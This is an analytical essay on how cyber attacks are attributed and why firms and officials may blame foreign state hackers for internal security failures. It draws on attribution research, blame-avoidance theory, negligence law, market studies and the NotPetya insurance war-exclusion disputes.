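# Incentives for firms and officials to blame foreign hackers for internal failures

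## How the cause of a cyber incident is established

In computer security, attribution is a judgement about who carried out a digital attack, stated with some degree of confidence. Governments, security companies, journalists and victims all make such judgements. An organisation that suffers a breach or an outage is often the first to speak about the cause, and sometimes it blames a foreign attacker before anyone has finished investigating. On 10 March 2025 the social media platform X went down several times. Its owner, Elon Musk, posted that "a large, coordinated group and/or a country" was involved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk claims X being targeted in ‘massive cyberattack’* (2025), and later that day told a television interviewer that the attack came from internet addresses "in the Ukraine area". In the same interview, quoted in CyberScoop's *X suffered a DDoS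 attack*, he also said "We're not sure exactly what happened." *The Trump administration says it has no clue who was behind the cyberattack on X* (Madhani and Miller, 2025) reported that US officials still did not know who was responsible a day later.

A hostile-state claim is a public statement or hint that a foreign government caused an incident. It usually competes with a less flattering explanation, internal failure. An internal failure is a fault the organisation could have prevented, such as poor design, missing security controls or ignored warnings. Both explanations can be true, which is much of the reason the cause is difficult to establish.

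### What attribution rests on

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how investigators usually trace an attack. They first examine the attacker's techniques and any malicious code, then the servers that controlled the code, and then who would have wanted to attack the victim. They add what other governments and companies know, test rival explanations, and state how confident they are in their conclusion.

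*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) reviews the clues investigators use, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. Rare code can be close to a signature, while code that circulates widely is weak evidence. Researchers concluded that the same developers wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that hardly anyone else could have had. Servers help because attackers reuse them across operations. Targets help too, since the theft of card numbers suggests criminals and the theft of military plans suggests an intelligence agency. Timing can also be revealing. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they pointed out that the group's control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. But working hours and traces of language in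 code are easy to fake, so investigators use both mainly to support a case that already rests on other evidence.

The best evidence often lies outside the victim's network. In 1998 US investigators found that someone had been stealing files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. To identify the thief, a military team combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. The team could attribute the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after this work. A private company has no satellites or intercepts, so if it names a state on its own authority, it normally does so on weaker evidence than a capable government would have.

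Rid and Buchanan also observe that certainty tends to fall as the questions get broader. Forensic traces may show exactly how an intruder got in, but investigators still have to judge the intruder's motive and who paid for the work. The quality of attribution also falls when investigators have less time, though a quick attribution can still be right. In 2016, according to Rich in *The U.S. Leans on Private Firms to Expose Foreign Hackers*, the security firm CrowdStrike identified two Russian state-sponsored groups inside the Democratic National Committee's network within a day of starting work, and the US government confirmed Russia's role months later. Investigators can work this quickly when they recognise a group's behaviour from earlier intrusions.

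Official investigators have a scale for stating how sure they are about who carried out an attack. As the Congressional Research Service sets it out, high confidence means beyond reasonable doubt and with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means clear and convincing evidence that still leaves alternatives open, and low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. Corporate statements rarely use such a scale. In February 2024, one day after detecting an intrusion, the American health company UnitedHealth Group told investors that a "suspected nation-state associated" attacker had entered its systems, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). SC Media's *Change Healthcare attack linked to state-backed threat actors* reports that the company named no government and gave no evidence. Readers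 therefore could not tell whether "suspected" was based on a strong forensic match, a hunch or something in between.

### Why an internet address proves little

Every machine that exchanges data over the internet uses a numerical address, and anyone can look up roughly which country an address belongs to. The address is therefore the first clue a victim sees and the easiest to repeat on television, but at best it identifies the last machine that passed the traffic on.

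The X outage looked like a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which someone floods a service with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it. Attackers usually hijack thousands of cameras and home routers and direct them remotely without the owners' knowledge. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told reporters that even if all the traffic had come from Ukrainian addresses, which Liska doubted, the machines were most likely controlled by somebody who could be anywhere. Attackers can also fake the addresses. Most DDoS attacks use a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection, so nothing checks the return address. David Warburton of F5 Labs told CyberScoop that this lets attackers make all their traffic seem to come from a single country.

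An intruder who wants to steal files cannot use a false return address, because the files have to arrive somewhere, so such intruders use relays instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes that most China-linked groups now send their traffic through large networks of hijacked routers and other devices, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, which it published with agencies from nine other countries in April 2026. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The traffic enters at one point, passes through several devices and leaves through a machine that is usually in the same region as the target. A Chinese operation against a British company would probably appear in the company's records as a connection from Britain or somewhere near it. Several groups may share a network, so recognising the network does not show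 which group was using it.

Even if the attacker is in the country that the IP address suggests, they may be a criminal or activist who is not acting for its government. A United Nations group of governmental experts concluded in 2021 that an attack's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state, and that anyone who accuses a state should substantiate the accusation.

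### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders often cannot examine even the IP addresses involved in an incident, because these are in the victim's logs. Logs are automatic records of what happened on a system, and they are the main evidence for both what went wrong and who did it. After the X outage, CyberScoop approached six companies that track malicious traffic, and all either had no knowledge of the cause or declined to answer. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point Research said, "Only they know what and from where [it] hit them." Nicholas Reese, who teaches cyber operations at New York University, told reporters that nobody could definitively verify Musk's claims without X's technical data, and that the chance of X releasing it was "pretty low".

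The victim has only partial control over the evidence. Malicious code spreads to other networks, where other people can study it, and customers sometimes keep their own records. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered an intrusion into Microsoft's email service and told Microsoft, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The victim also does not always know the cause, because some attackers alter the timestamps in logs to hinder investigators, and an organisation with weak security may never have recorded the relevant events. Still, in the first days an outsider mostly has to take the victim's word or suspend judgement.

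The Congressional Research Service ranks sources of attribution by authority, with court findings at the top, then indictments and official statements, then research by security firms, then news reports that rely on unnamed officials. Victims typically have the most evidence, but their claims rank last, in a category the Service labels "conjecture", because victims rarely publish evidence or analysis.

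Hiring an outside security firm helps only partly, because the client gives the firm its access and pays for the work. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper on how analysts describe hacking groups, criticizes "overzealous customers" who are intent on blaming an attacker. Rich adds that the firms themselves face commercial pressure, since the press tends to cite whichever company names a culprit first, and the industry has no agreed standard of proof.

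Mandatory reporting could widen access somewhat. A US law requires companies in critical sectors such as energy and health to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, but the requirement depends on a detailed rule from the agency. CISA aimed to finalize the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). That month, the law firm Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reported that the agency had still not announced when it would publish the rule. Even with the rule in force, officials would receive the victim's account first.

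### Who did it, and why it was possible

Attribution identifies only who carried out an attack. To establish why the attack was possible, investigators need separate evidence of how engineers had configured the system, which updates they had skipped, what warnings managers had received and what they did about them. Investigators can answer either question without answering the other.

In Microsoft's 2023 intrusion, it was easier to establish who was responsible than how they got in. The attackers were a nation-state actor, a hacking group that works for a government or under its direction, in this case China's. But when a US government review board reported in 2024, Microsoft still could not explain exactly how the group had done it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. The board nonetheless found enough avoidable errors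 to call the intrusion "preventable", in a summary quoted in Schneier's (2024) *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. At X, a weakness in the company's defences was easier to establish than the attacker's identity, and it mattered whoever the attacker was. Engadget's *Security researchers aren't buying Musk's spin on the cyberattack* cites reporting by Wired that some of X's servers sat outside the protective service that should have shielded them from floods of traffic.

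Public statements tend to conflate who attacked with why the defences failed. "A sophisticated state actor attacked us" explains the failure only if the attacker needed that sophistication to get in. Often a simple method is enough. Rid and Buchanan recount how intruders entered the security firm RSA with an email entitled "2011 Recruitment Plan", which an employee retrieved from the junk folder and opened. The attackers reportedly then used what they took from RSA against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

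Together, the two questions distinguish four situations in which someone may blame a hostile state. In one, there was no attack, but someone blamed hackers after a server ran out of capacity or an update went wrong. Ruling out an attack also takes evidence, because attackers can disguise their work as an accident or incompetence (Edwards et al., 2017).

Alternatively, the attack was real but the accused state had nothing to do with it. The culprit might be a gang using ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment), a bored teenager, or an employee with a grudge. The organisation is then a genuine victim, but it has still misinformed the public about who harmed it, and it may also have been careless.

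In some cases a state did carry out the attack, but through a weakness the organisation could have fixed. Blaming the state is then accurate but doesn't excuse the organisation. These cases are easy to misjudge because confirming the attacker's identity can seem to clear the organisation on every other point.

Finally, a state may have carried out the attack in a way that would have beaten reasonable defences as well. Stuxnet is a plausible example. It used four or five zero-days, which are flaws unknown to defenders and against which there is usually no defence until someone notices them. Its makers also needed detailed knowledge of a heavily guarded plant and, very probably, centrifuges of the same type to practise on. But reasonable defences can sometimes stop an attack that uses a zero-day, because the flaw may get an intruder past only one layer of security, and a well-run network has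 other layers and staff watching for intruders. The fair test is whether the attack would have beaten the defences that a careful organisation of that kind would have had at the time. Naming the state explains most of the incident only if it would have.

### Lies, motivated guesses and honest errors

A false claim about the cause of an incident can be a lie, an honest error, or a motivated guess, which falls between the two. Someone who lies knows when making the claim that the evidence points elsewhere or that there is none. Someone who makes an honest error has investigated properly but drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps because the attacker planted clues. Someone who makes a motivated guess more or less believes the claim, but accepted it on weaker evidence than they would have required for an unwelcome conclusion.

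A lie, an honest error and a motivated guess look identical from outside on the day of the statement. Records of what the speaker knew and when can help tell them apart. An engineer's message that traces an outage to a failed update, sent to an executive who then blames foreign hackers, would be strong evidence of a lie. Notes that weigh rival explanations, a stated level of confidence, and a prompt public finding or admission that the claim was false or unsupported all suggest honest error. A motivated guess shows up as uneven scrutiny. Investigators pursue the foreign lead and never test the more ordinary explanation, or the press office drops the many caveats in a technical report. Rid and Buchanan describe how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Analysts and managers lean towards the finding they expect, and this bias can grow as reports move up the organisation. In their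 hypothetical example, Saudi investigators discover that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company and assume that Iran gave the orders, although the evidence does not fully support it.

In his interview, Musk mentioned Ukraine but admitted he was uncertain, which fits a guess better than a lie. Nobody outside X can tell which it was without the company's internal messages.

Hints are even harder to correct, because the speaker may never state what listeners conclude. In a 2012 speech the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on that same Saudi oil company and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. Newspapers around the world took this as an accusation. Panetta had not stated a link between the two, so there would have been no false statement to correct if the implication had turned out to be wrong.

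Doubts about who was responsible can also prove wrong. Edwards and colleagues recall that experts were sceptical when the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony, until further evidence emerged, some of it from the FBI. An unproven claim may still be true, and a single false claim is weak evidence of motive, though a series of them is stronger evidence. An organisation making honest errors can be expected to blame a foreign state for its own faults sometimes and itself for a foreign state's actions at other times. If it nearly always errs by blaming foreign states, self-interest becomes the likelier explanation, even without an incriminating message. This comparison needs some care, since a company that wrongly blames itself may attract much less press attention than one that wrongly blames a foreign government.

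## What an organisation gains by naming a foreign state

Self-interest can explain a run of false hostile-state claims only if the people who make them expect to gain, and some evidently do. Mike Egan, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told a panel at the RSAC security conference that some clients want to publicly name a government because it makes people think "how could we possibly stop this from happening?" Egan called this a misconception but could see its appeal, according to Channel Dive (2026). Whether such clients are right depends partly on their audience, since customers, judges, regulators and voters care about different things. The people who draft the statement also have their own interests.

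### Reputation

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore look for scapegoats and pass responsibility to others. Christopher Hood, whose terms Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) adopt, divides the participants in disputes over blame into blame makers and blame takers. An organisation that has just lost its customers' records is about to become a blame taker, but it may be able to become a blame maker instead if it accuses someone else quickly enough.

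A foreign state is convenient to blame. If a company blames a supplier, the supplier can produce contracts and emails, and can sue. A foreign government seldom does either, and an audience that already distrusts it will probably ignore its denials. The accusation is also believable, since states do break into companies. The accuser usually holds the logs that would show whether it is true.

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, which draws on experiments on how people react to corporate crises, suggests why the culprit's identity should matter. People look for the cause of any sudden bad event, and the more responsible they think the organisation was, the more its reputation suffers and the angrier people become. Coombs sorts crises into three groups by how much responsibility people usually assign to the organisation. They assign very little when it looks like a victim,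 as after a natural disaster or when an outsider tampers with its products, somewhat more after a technical accident, and by far the most after human error or misconduct.

A data breach doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it involves a real intruder, as in product tampering, but may also involve an administrator who ignored a warning for six months. Blaming a foreign intelligence service early encourages people to see the organisation as a victim. Being seen as a victim is also cheaper. Coombs recommends apologies and compensation for the crises that threaten a reputation most, but finds that after an accident a full apology protects a company no better than an excuse combined with concern for those affected.

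Coombs's work also suggests when the excuse will fail. People judge an organisation more harshly if it has had similar crises before or has a record of treating customers badly, so a third breach in five years is hard to present as bad luck. Managers who say events were beyond their control need solid evidence. If journalists settle on a different explanation, most of the public will hear the journalists' version.

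The amount of reputation a company can save by blaming a foreign state varies a good deal from breach to breach. *Hacking corporate reputations*, an article in the Review of Finance, reports that unexpected breaches reduce the value of a company's shares and brand and drive customers away. But *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021), which covers 45 companies between 2002 and 2018, finds a loss of reputation only after the largest and most prominent breaches, and puts it at 5–9%. Its measure of reputation rose by 26–29% after an average breach, an odd result that raises doubts about the measure. If the general pattern is right, most breached companies have little reason to take risks with an excuse, and the temptation arises mainly after breaches that make the news.

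### Courts and regulators

People who sue a company over a breach often allege negligence. Broadly, they must show that the company owed them a duty to protect their data, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them harm of a kind it could have foreseen. Reasonable care means roughly the precautions a careful organisation of the same kind would have taken, so a defendant can argue that those precautions would not have stopped a foreign government.

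This works for some attacks but probably not for most. *Nation-State-Sponsored Attacks* (New York Law Journal, 2022), by lawyers at the firm Sidley, calls state-backed attacks highly sophisticated but also observes that the attackers tend to pick companies whose outdated software has publicly known flaws. Experts may recommend the same precautions against a state as against anyone else. One of the article's examples is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in early 2022 reported an attack, probably by a state, that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The intruders used a flaw that the organisation had not fixed, although it was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and CISA had published an advisory about it the previous September. In a negligence case on facts like these, the attacker's skill would hardly matter, because the argument would be about why nobody had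 installed the update.

A defendant can also argue that the hackers caused the loss, because courts sometimes treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the real cause and excuse the person whose carelessness made it easier. Courts are reluctant to do this when the neglected precaution was meant to prevent that very crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock, for example, is unlikely to escape liability for a burglary this way. Companies buy security because people try to break in, and a break-in is no less foreseeable when the intruder works for a government. Official warnings weaken the argument further. In March 2022 President Biden publicly urged American companies to strengthen their defences because Russia was considering cyberattacks, and a company that did nothing after that would struggle to call a Russian attack unforeseeable.

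*Rise Of Nation-State Hacks Doesn't Give Cos. A Free Pass* (Kochman, 2019) reported that attorneys on both sides of breach suits thought attributing a hack to a state probably wouldn't matter if the company's defences were poor. This is professional opinion, not a count of judgments. Even a count might miss some of the benefit of blaming a state, because companies settle many breach suits before trial, and the claim could lower a settlement without appearing in any ruling.

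The claim may be more useful in disputes about harm. Claimants often fear that thieves will use their data for fraud, and a company can reply that intelligence agencies don't open credit cards with stolen data. But some state hackers steal money. The New York Law Journal article mentions a group with links to the North Korean government that reportedly took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016. Egan also warned that customers may find a foreign government more alarming than a thief, and may wonder what it plans to do with their data.

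Regulators also want to know whether the organisation took reasonable precautions, but they have more freedom than a court in how they respond. Some have been lenient. US insurance regulators, for example, imposed no fine on the health insurer Anthem after investigators linked its breach to a foreign government. Naming a state also changes which officials a company deals with. The Sidley lawyers tell companies to expect close coordination with the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency, which want the company's logs and continued cooperation. A company that helps these agencies track a foreign group can present itself to regulators as a partner, although it is hard to know how often this has softened a penalty.

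### Politicians, managers and the authors of the statement

Leaders of public bodies answer to voters and parliamentary committees rather than shareholders. A minister's critics treat a crashed website or a leaked database as evidence of incompetence. If a hostile government caused the failure, the debate shifts to national defence, and opponents who would have demanded a resignation may hesitate for fear of seeming to side with the enemy.

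Managers below the minister also have reasons to blame a foreign state. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. A manager can therefore expect more attention for a failure than for years of smooth running. Hinterleitner and Sager write that researchers usually explain blame avoidance by the losses that officeholders fear, including losses to their careers. Blaming a cause outside the department can help protect the manager's job.

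In a company, the head of security usually knows most about an intrusion and is also the person most likely to lose a job if the cause was a missed update. That person briefs executives, who may have turned down a request for a larger security budget. The executives instruct the lawyers and press officers who write the company's statement. Several of these people look less at fault if the attacker was formidable, so a guess that suits them can end up in the statement without anyone lying.

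The people who draft a company's statement don't always agree, and the outcome may decide whether the company names an attacker. On the RSAC panel, Egan advised companies to stay quiet if a news report names the attacker before they do. Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks at the consultancy FTI, disagreed: "If you don't fill that gap, somebody else will." Egan attributed this to the difference between a lawyer and a communications consultant. Clients judge a communications consultant largely by this week's coverage, whereas a lawyer has to think about how the statement will sound in court three years later.

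### When a risky claim is still worth making

A simple model shows how these gains compare with the risk of exposure. Let E be what the organisation gains before anyone corrects the claim, and let L be the further gain if no correction ever comes. Let C be the cost of exposure and q its probability. The organisation gets E in either case. After that it gets L with probability 1 − q, or pays C with probability q. In purely selfish terms, the claim pays if

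E + (1 − q)L > qC

Collecting the terms in q gives E + L > q(L + C), so the claim pays as long as

q < (E + L) / (L + C)

With invented values of E = 10, L = 30 and C = 20, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8, so the organisation comes out ahead on average if the chance of exposure is below 80%. With no early gain (E = 0), the threshold falls to 30/50, or 0.6. At a 70% chance of exposure, the claim is worth 10 + 9 − 14 = 5 on average with the early gain and −5 without it. The early gain makes up for the expected loss because the organisation keeps it even if the truth comes out.

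If E is larger than C, the threshold is above 1 and the organisation gains from the claim even when exposure is certain. That could happen when a lot depends on the next few days, for instance when an executive is about to face a hostile committee or a large customer is deciding whether to renew a contract.

Some evidence suggests that the first days matter a lot. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 incidents at US listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost $309 million in market value on the day the news appeared and $619 million over three days, and losses were larger when outlets such as the Financial Times or CNN carried the story. Customers' feelings can fade within months. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* followed Facebook users after the Cambridge Analytica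 scandal and found that differences between those whose data was involved and other users had disappeared within six months. Official findings often take longer. For example, the US review board that examined the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft did not report until the following year.

The person who makes the claim may also care less about the distant future than the organisation should. Suppose a chief executive who expects to leave soon gives half the normal weight to everything after the first few weeks. This doubles E relative to the other terms in the formula and raises the threshold in the invented example from 0.8 to 1. The executive would then gain on average from making the claim unless exposure was certain, while the organisation would lose on average if the chance of exposure was above 80%.

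The model is crude, and some of what it omits would make blaming a state less attractive. It compares making the claim with a payoff of zero, but admitting the mistake may have a higher payoff. Naming a state can also be expensive even if nobody disproves the claim, because of insurance exclusions and disclosure rules. An organisation caught making a false claim will find it harder to persuade people next time. The model's numbers also depend on each other, since a dramatic accusation brings a larger early gain but attracts more investigators.

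Musk's phrase "and/or a country" was vague enough that it would have been hard to disprove, whoever attacked X. A hint like this may bring much of the early gain, with far less damage if the claim is exposed. The model also has only two outcomes, whereas a real correction may confirm that a state was responsible and still find that the organisation's defences were poor.

People who make these claims may not calculate anything. Someone who has convinced themselves of a motivated guess will treat q as close to zero, because they expect the investigation to prove them right. So even severe penalties for exposure may not deter them.

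### Whether the excuse works

In an ideal experiment, researchers would tell some people that a foreign government had broken into a company and tell others that an ordinary criminal had. They would keep everything else the same and measure how much each group blamed the company. The best large experiments on a comparable excuse are about politicians who dismiss true stories as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no response or the politician claiming that the story was false. In these denials, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or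 accused political opponents of being behind the story.

Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. Across four of the experiments, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and accusing opponents raised it by 0.21, which are moderate effects for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Accusing opponents had the largest effect on members of the politician's own party, raising support by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support among members of the other party by 0.17.

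The claims mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. Only one of four tests found a gain, and in that one the politician had accused opponents. A further experiment by Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can also eliminate the benefit. A breached company is in a better position than a politician on video because it usually holds the evidence. If these results carry over to breaches, the excuse should work best in the first days, before anyone outside the company has seen the logs.

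But the analogy is loose, because the politicians denied that the event had happened at all, which a company can't do when its customers' data is for sale or its website is down. It can only dispute who was responsible. Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* may therefore be a better guide. They tested how the public reacts when political executives accept or deflect responsibility for a crisis. Accepting responsibility worked better, in both invented and real-world scenarios, because people thought more highly of the executive as a leader. Schiff and colleagues found the reverse when they compared responses directly. In an experiment with 2,996 people, crying fake news earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, although a plain denial did not clearly beat an apology, and crying fake news did not clearly beat a plain denial. The results are compatible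 if people reward a leader for taking charge of a crisis but not for confessing to an offensive remark, and a data breach looks more like a crisis.

There is less research on breaches themselves. *Ascribing responsibility for online security and data breaches* (Carre, Curtis and Jones, 2018) found that respondents held companies more responsible than individuals for data security, which suggests that the public is not looking for reasons to excuse a breached company. *The Role of Corporate Reputation and Crisis Response Strategies* (Gwebu, Wang and Wang, 2018) found that only certain responses reduced the financial damage of a breach, and that a good prior reputation helped to protect a company's value. Neither study tested what happens when a company names a foreign state.

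The University of Lynchburg's *The Blame Game*, a summary of work by the operations researcher Dr. Angelis, advises a company to describe an attack as sophisticated when the breach hits a few chosen customers. It argues that onlookers will otherwise decide that the victims were careless and the company is an easy target. For a mass breach, it recommends accepting responsibility and paying compensation. The summary doesn't mention states, but a government is the most obvious example of a sophisticated attacker. The advice also depends on the attack having been sophisticated, which a company under pressure may be inclined to assume.

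Share prices are another test, since investors have money at stake and may be harder to persuade. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied 287 breaches at 95 listed US companies over a decade. Returns fell when shareholders attributed the breach to internal causes that were likely to persist, which made the company look "broken". The company's ceremonial responses and the tone of media coverage softened the effect. This is the best market evidence that blaming an outsider might help, because a foreign attack sounds external and exceptional. But investors could still conclude that the weakness the attacker used was internal and lasting.

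The evidence on other signs of internal fault is less consistent. *Risk Management Reputation and Cyber attacks*, a set of research slides, reports that companies without board oversight of risk lost an additional 4.0% of their value around the announcement of an attack. Companies attacked repeatedly within a year lost an additional 2.5%, though that estimate was statistically significant in only two of seven versions of the analysis. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali instead found larger losses after a first attack than after repeated ones.

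Studies disagree about whether cyber incidents move share prices much. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) used news reports from 2012 to 2022 and first found an average fall of about 0.89%. The fall was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the higher volatility of share prices around such events and the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) looked at company accounts instead, because earlier share-price studies had found negative, flat and even positive reactions. It matched 338 attacked companies with similar ones and found lasting increases in spending and liabilities, as well as lower earnings. Both papers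 sorted incidents by type, such as data breach or ransomware, and not by attacker, so they can't show whether investors forgive a company more readily when the intruder worked for a government.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of economic espionage against US companies, some by hackers and some by employees. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies that thieves had targeted without success showed no such decline, so the likely cause is the loss of the secrets themselves. The paper does not measure how customers or investors react when a company blames a foreign government, but it does find that companies did not discuss the espionage on earnings calls, even after it had become public. Executives would presumably bring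 it up more often if blaming a foreign thief reliably impressed investors. The sample excludes breaches in which intruders took only customer data, which are the cases where a company has the most to explain to the public.

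## When naming a foreign state is costly

Embarrassment may explain why executives avoid mentioning a foreign thief on an earnings call, but companies also have financial reasons not to blame a government for a breach. Insurance is often the largest. Many policies contain a war exclusion, a clause that denies cover for losses caused by war or, in newer policies, by state-backed cyberattacks, so a company that blames a government could lose its payout. Channel Dive reports that at the RSAC conference in March 2026, Egan was already examining several clients' incidents with this clause in mind.

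### NotPetya and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. Intruders had broken into the Ukrainian maker of M.E.Doc, a program companies used to send tax data to the government, and hidden code in the program's updates. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, though most victims could not get their files back. The American drug company Merck received the updates through a server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court.

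Merck claimed on 26 "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss they did not exclude and expressly counted corrupted data as physical loss. One exclusion applied to "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. At first the insurers reserved their rights, neither accepting nor refusing the claim. In February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The insurers raised the exclusion in March, and in August most of them refused to pay. They cited their consultant, Kroll, which had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible.

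Insurers now gained by blaming a foreign state. The snack maker Mondelez claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, for the NotPetya attack, which had damaged 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2018 Zurich was still classing NotPetya as ransomware and citing it as a reason to buy cyber insurance, according to SecurityWeek's *Zurich Rejects Mondelez $100 Million NotPetya Insurance Claim Citing Act of War*. On 1 June it refused Mondelez's claim on the grounds that the attack was a hostile or warlike action by a government. It later withdrew the refusal, then renewed it (Masters 2022).

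Merck won twice in court. In December 2021 the trial judge found that the exclusion applied only to traditional forms of warfare. The judge reasoned that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks and could have changed their wording. On appeal, eight insurers, with $699 million at stake, argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The Appellate Division disagreed in May 2023 and held that the exclusion required military action. In the older cases it reviewed, courts had applied war exclusions to claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide made for use in the Vietnam War, and over a fire that a stray military flare started at a milk plant near Saigon. A court had refused to apply one to the loss of an airliner that hijackers blew up.

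The judges never decided whether Russia was responsible, because they found that the exclusion did not apply whoever had launched the attack. The ruling would therefore have been the same if Merck had blamed Russia in 2017, but Merck could not have known that then, and the dispute lasted more than six years. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before the judges were due to hear arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that Mondelez had already settled its Illinois case in October 2022, on the day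 its two-week trial was due to close. Those terms are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exclusion cost either company.

### What Lloyd's has required since 2023

Insurers responded by changing the wording, as the trial judge had said they could. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told the syndicates that sell insurance in its marketplace that every standalone cyber policy starting on or after 31 March 2023 must have a suitable exclusion for state-backed attacks. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists the minimum requirements. A policy must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. It must also state whether it covers computers outside the affected country and how the insurer and policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible.

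Syndicates can choose stricter wording, and the choice matters to a company deciding what to tell the press. The strictest model clause published by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriters, is *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*. It excludes any loss from a state's cyber operation, however small. The milder *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, excludes losses from operations that form part of a war. It also excludes losses from operations with a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security, or on its functioning through disruption of an essential service such as health care or banking.

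Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies one manufacturer's designs. The manufacturer has no cover under No. 1 but probably does under No. 4, because the theft has not stopped a country from functioning. Now suppose the same service shuts down a country's banks in peacetime, and the malicious software spreads to the manufacturer's computers abroad. No. 4 still covers the computers abroad, but not any in the country under attack. But if the operation is part of a war, No. 4 excludes the loss wherever the computers are.

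Lloyd's later tightened the rules, as its chief underwriting officer explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024). From July 2024 syndicates could no longer sell policies without a compliant clause. From January 2025 they also had to stop using clauses that covered wartime cyberattacks outside the warring states. They could still sell that cover explicitly, for example as a separate product. Insurers outside Lloyd's don't have to follow these rules. Simmons & Simmons notes that many of them still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War.

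Some companies probably overestimate the risk of losing an insurance payout by naming a government. A report by the broker Willis Towers Watson, which S&P Global cited in 2023, said one of the most common misconceptions was that all the model clauses exclude every state-backed attack, when only one does. An executive who believes this may avoid naming a government even though the company's policy would have paid.

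### How one sentence could affect a claim

Suppose a company announces, two days after a breach, that "a nation-state actor" broke into its network, then claims $50 million under a policy with the strictest model clause. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, which would normally be difficult because the logs belong to the company. But the clause requires both sides to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which may include a government's official accusation but is not limited to one. The insurer can therefore point to the company's own announcement and ask what it was based on.

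The announcement wouldn't settle the matter, since the company could reply that it had been guessing. But that would be awkward to admit just after telling customers that a foreign government had attacked it, and more awkward if the guess was self-serving. A false claim can therefore harm the company even if no outsider disproves it, because the company may have to disprove it itself to collect the insurance money.

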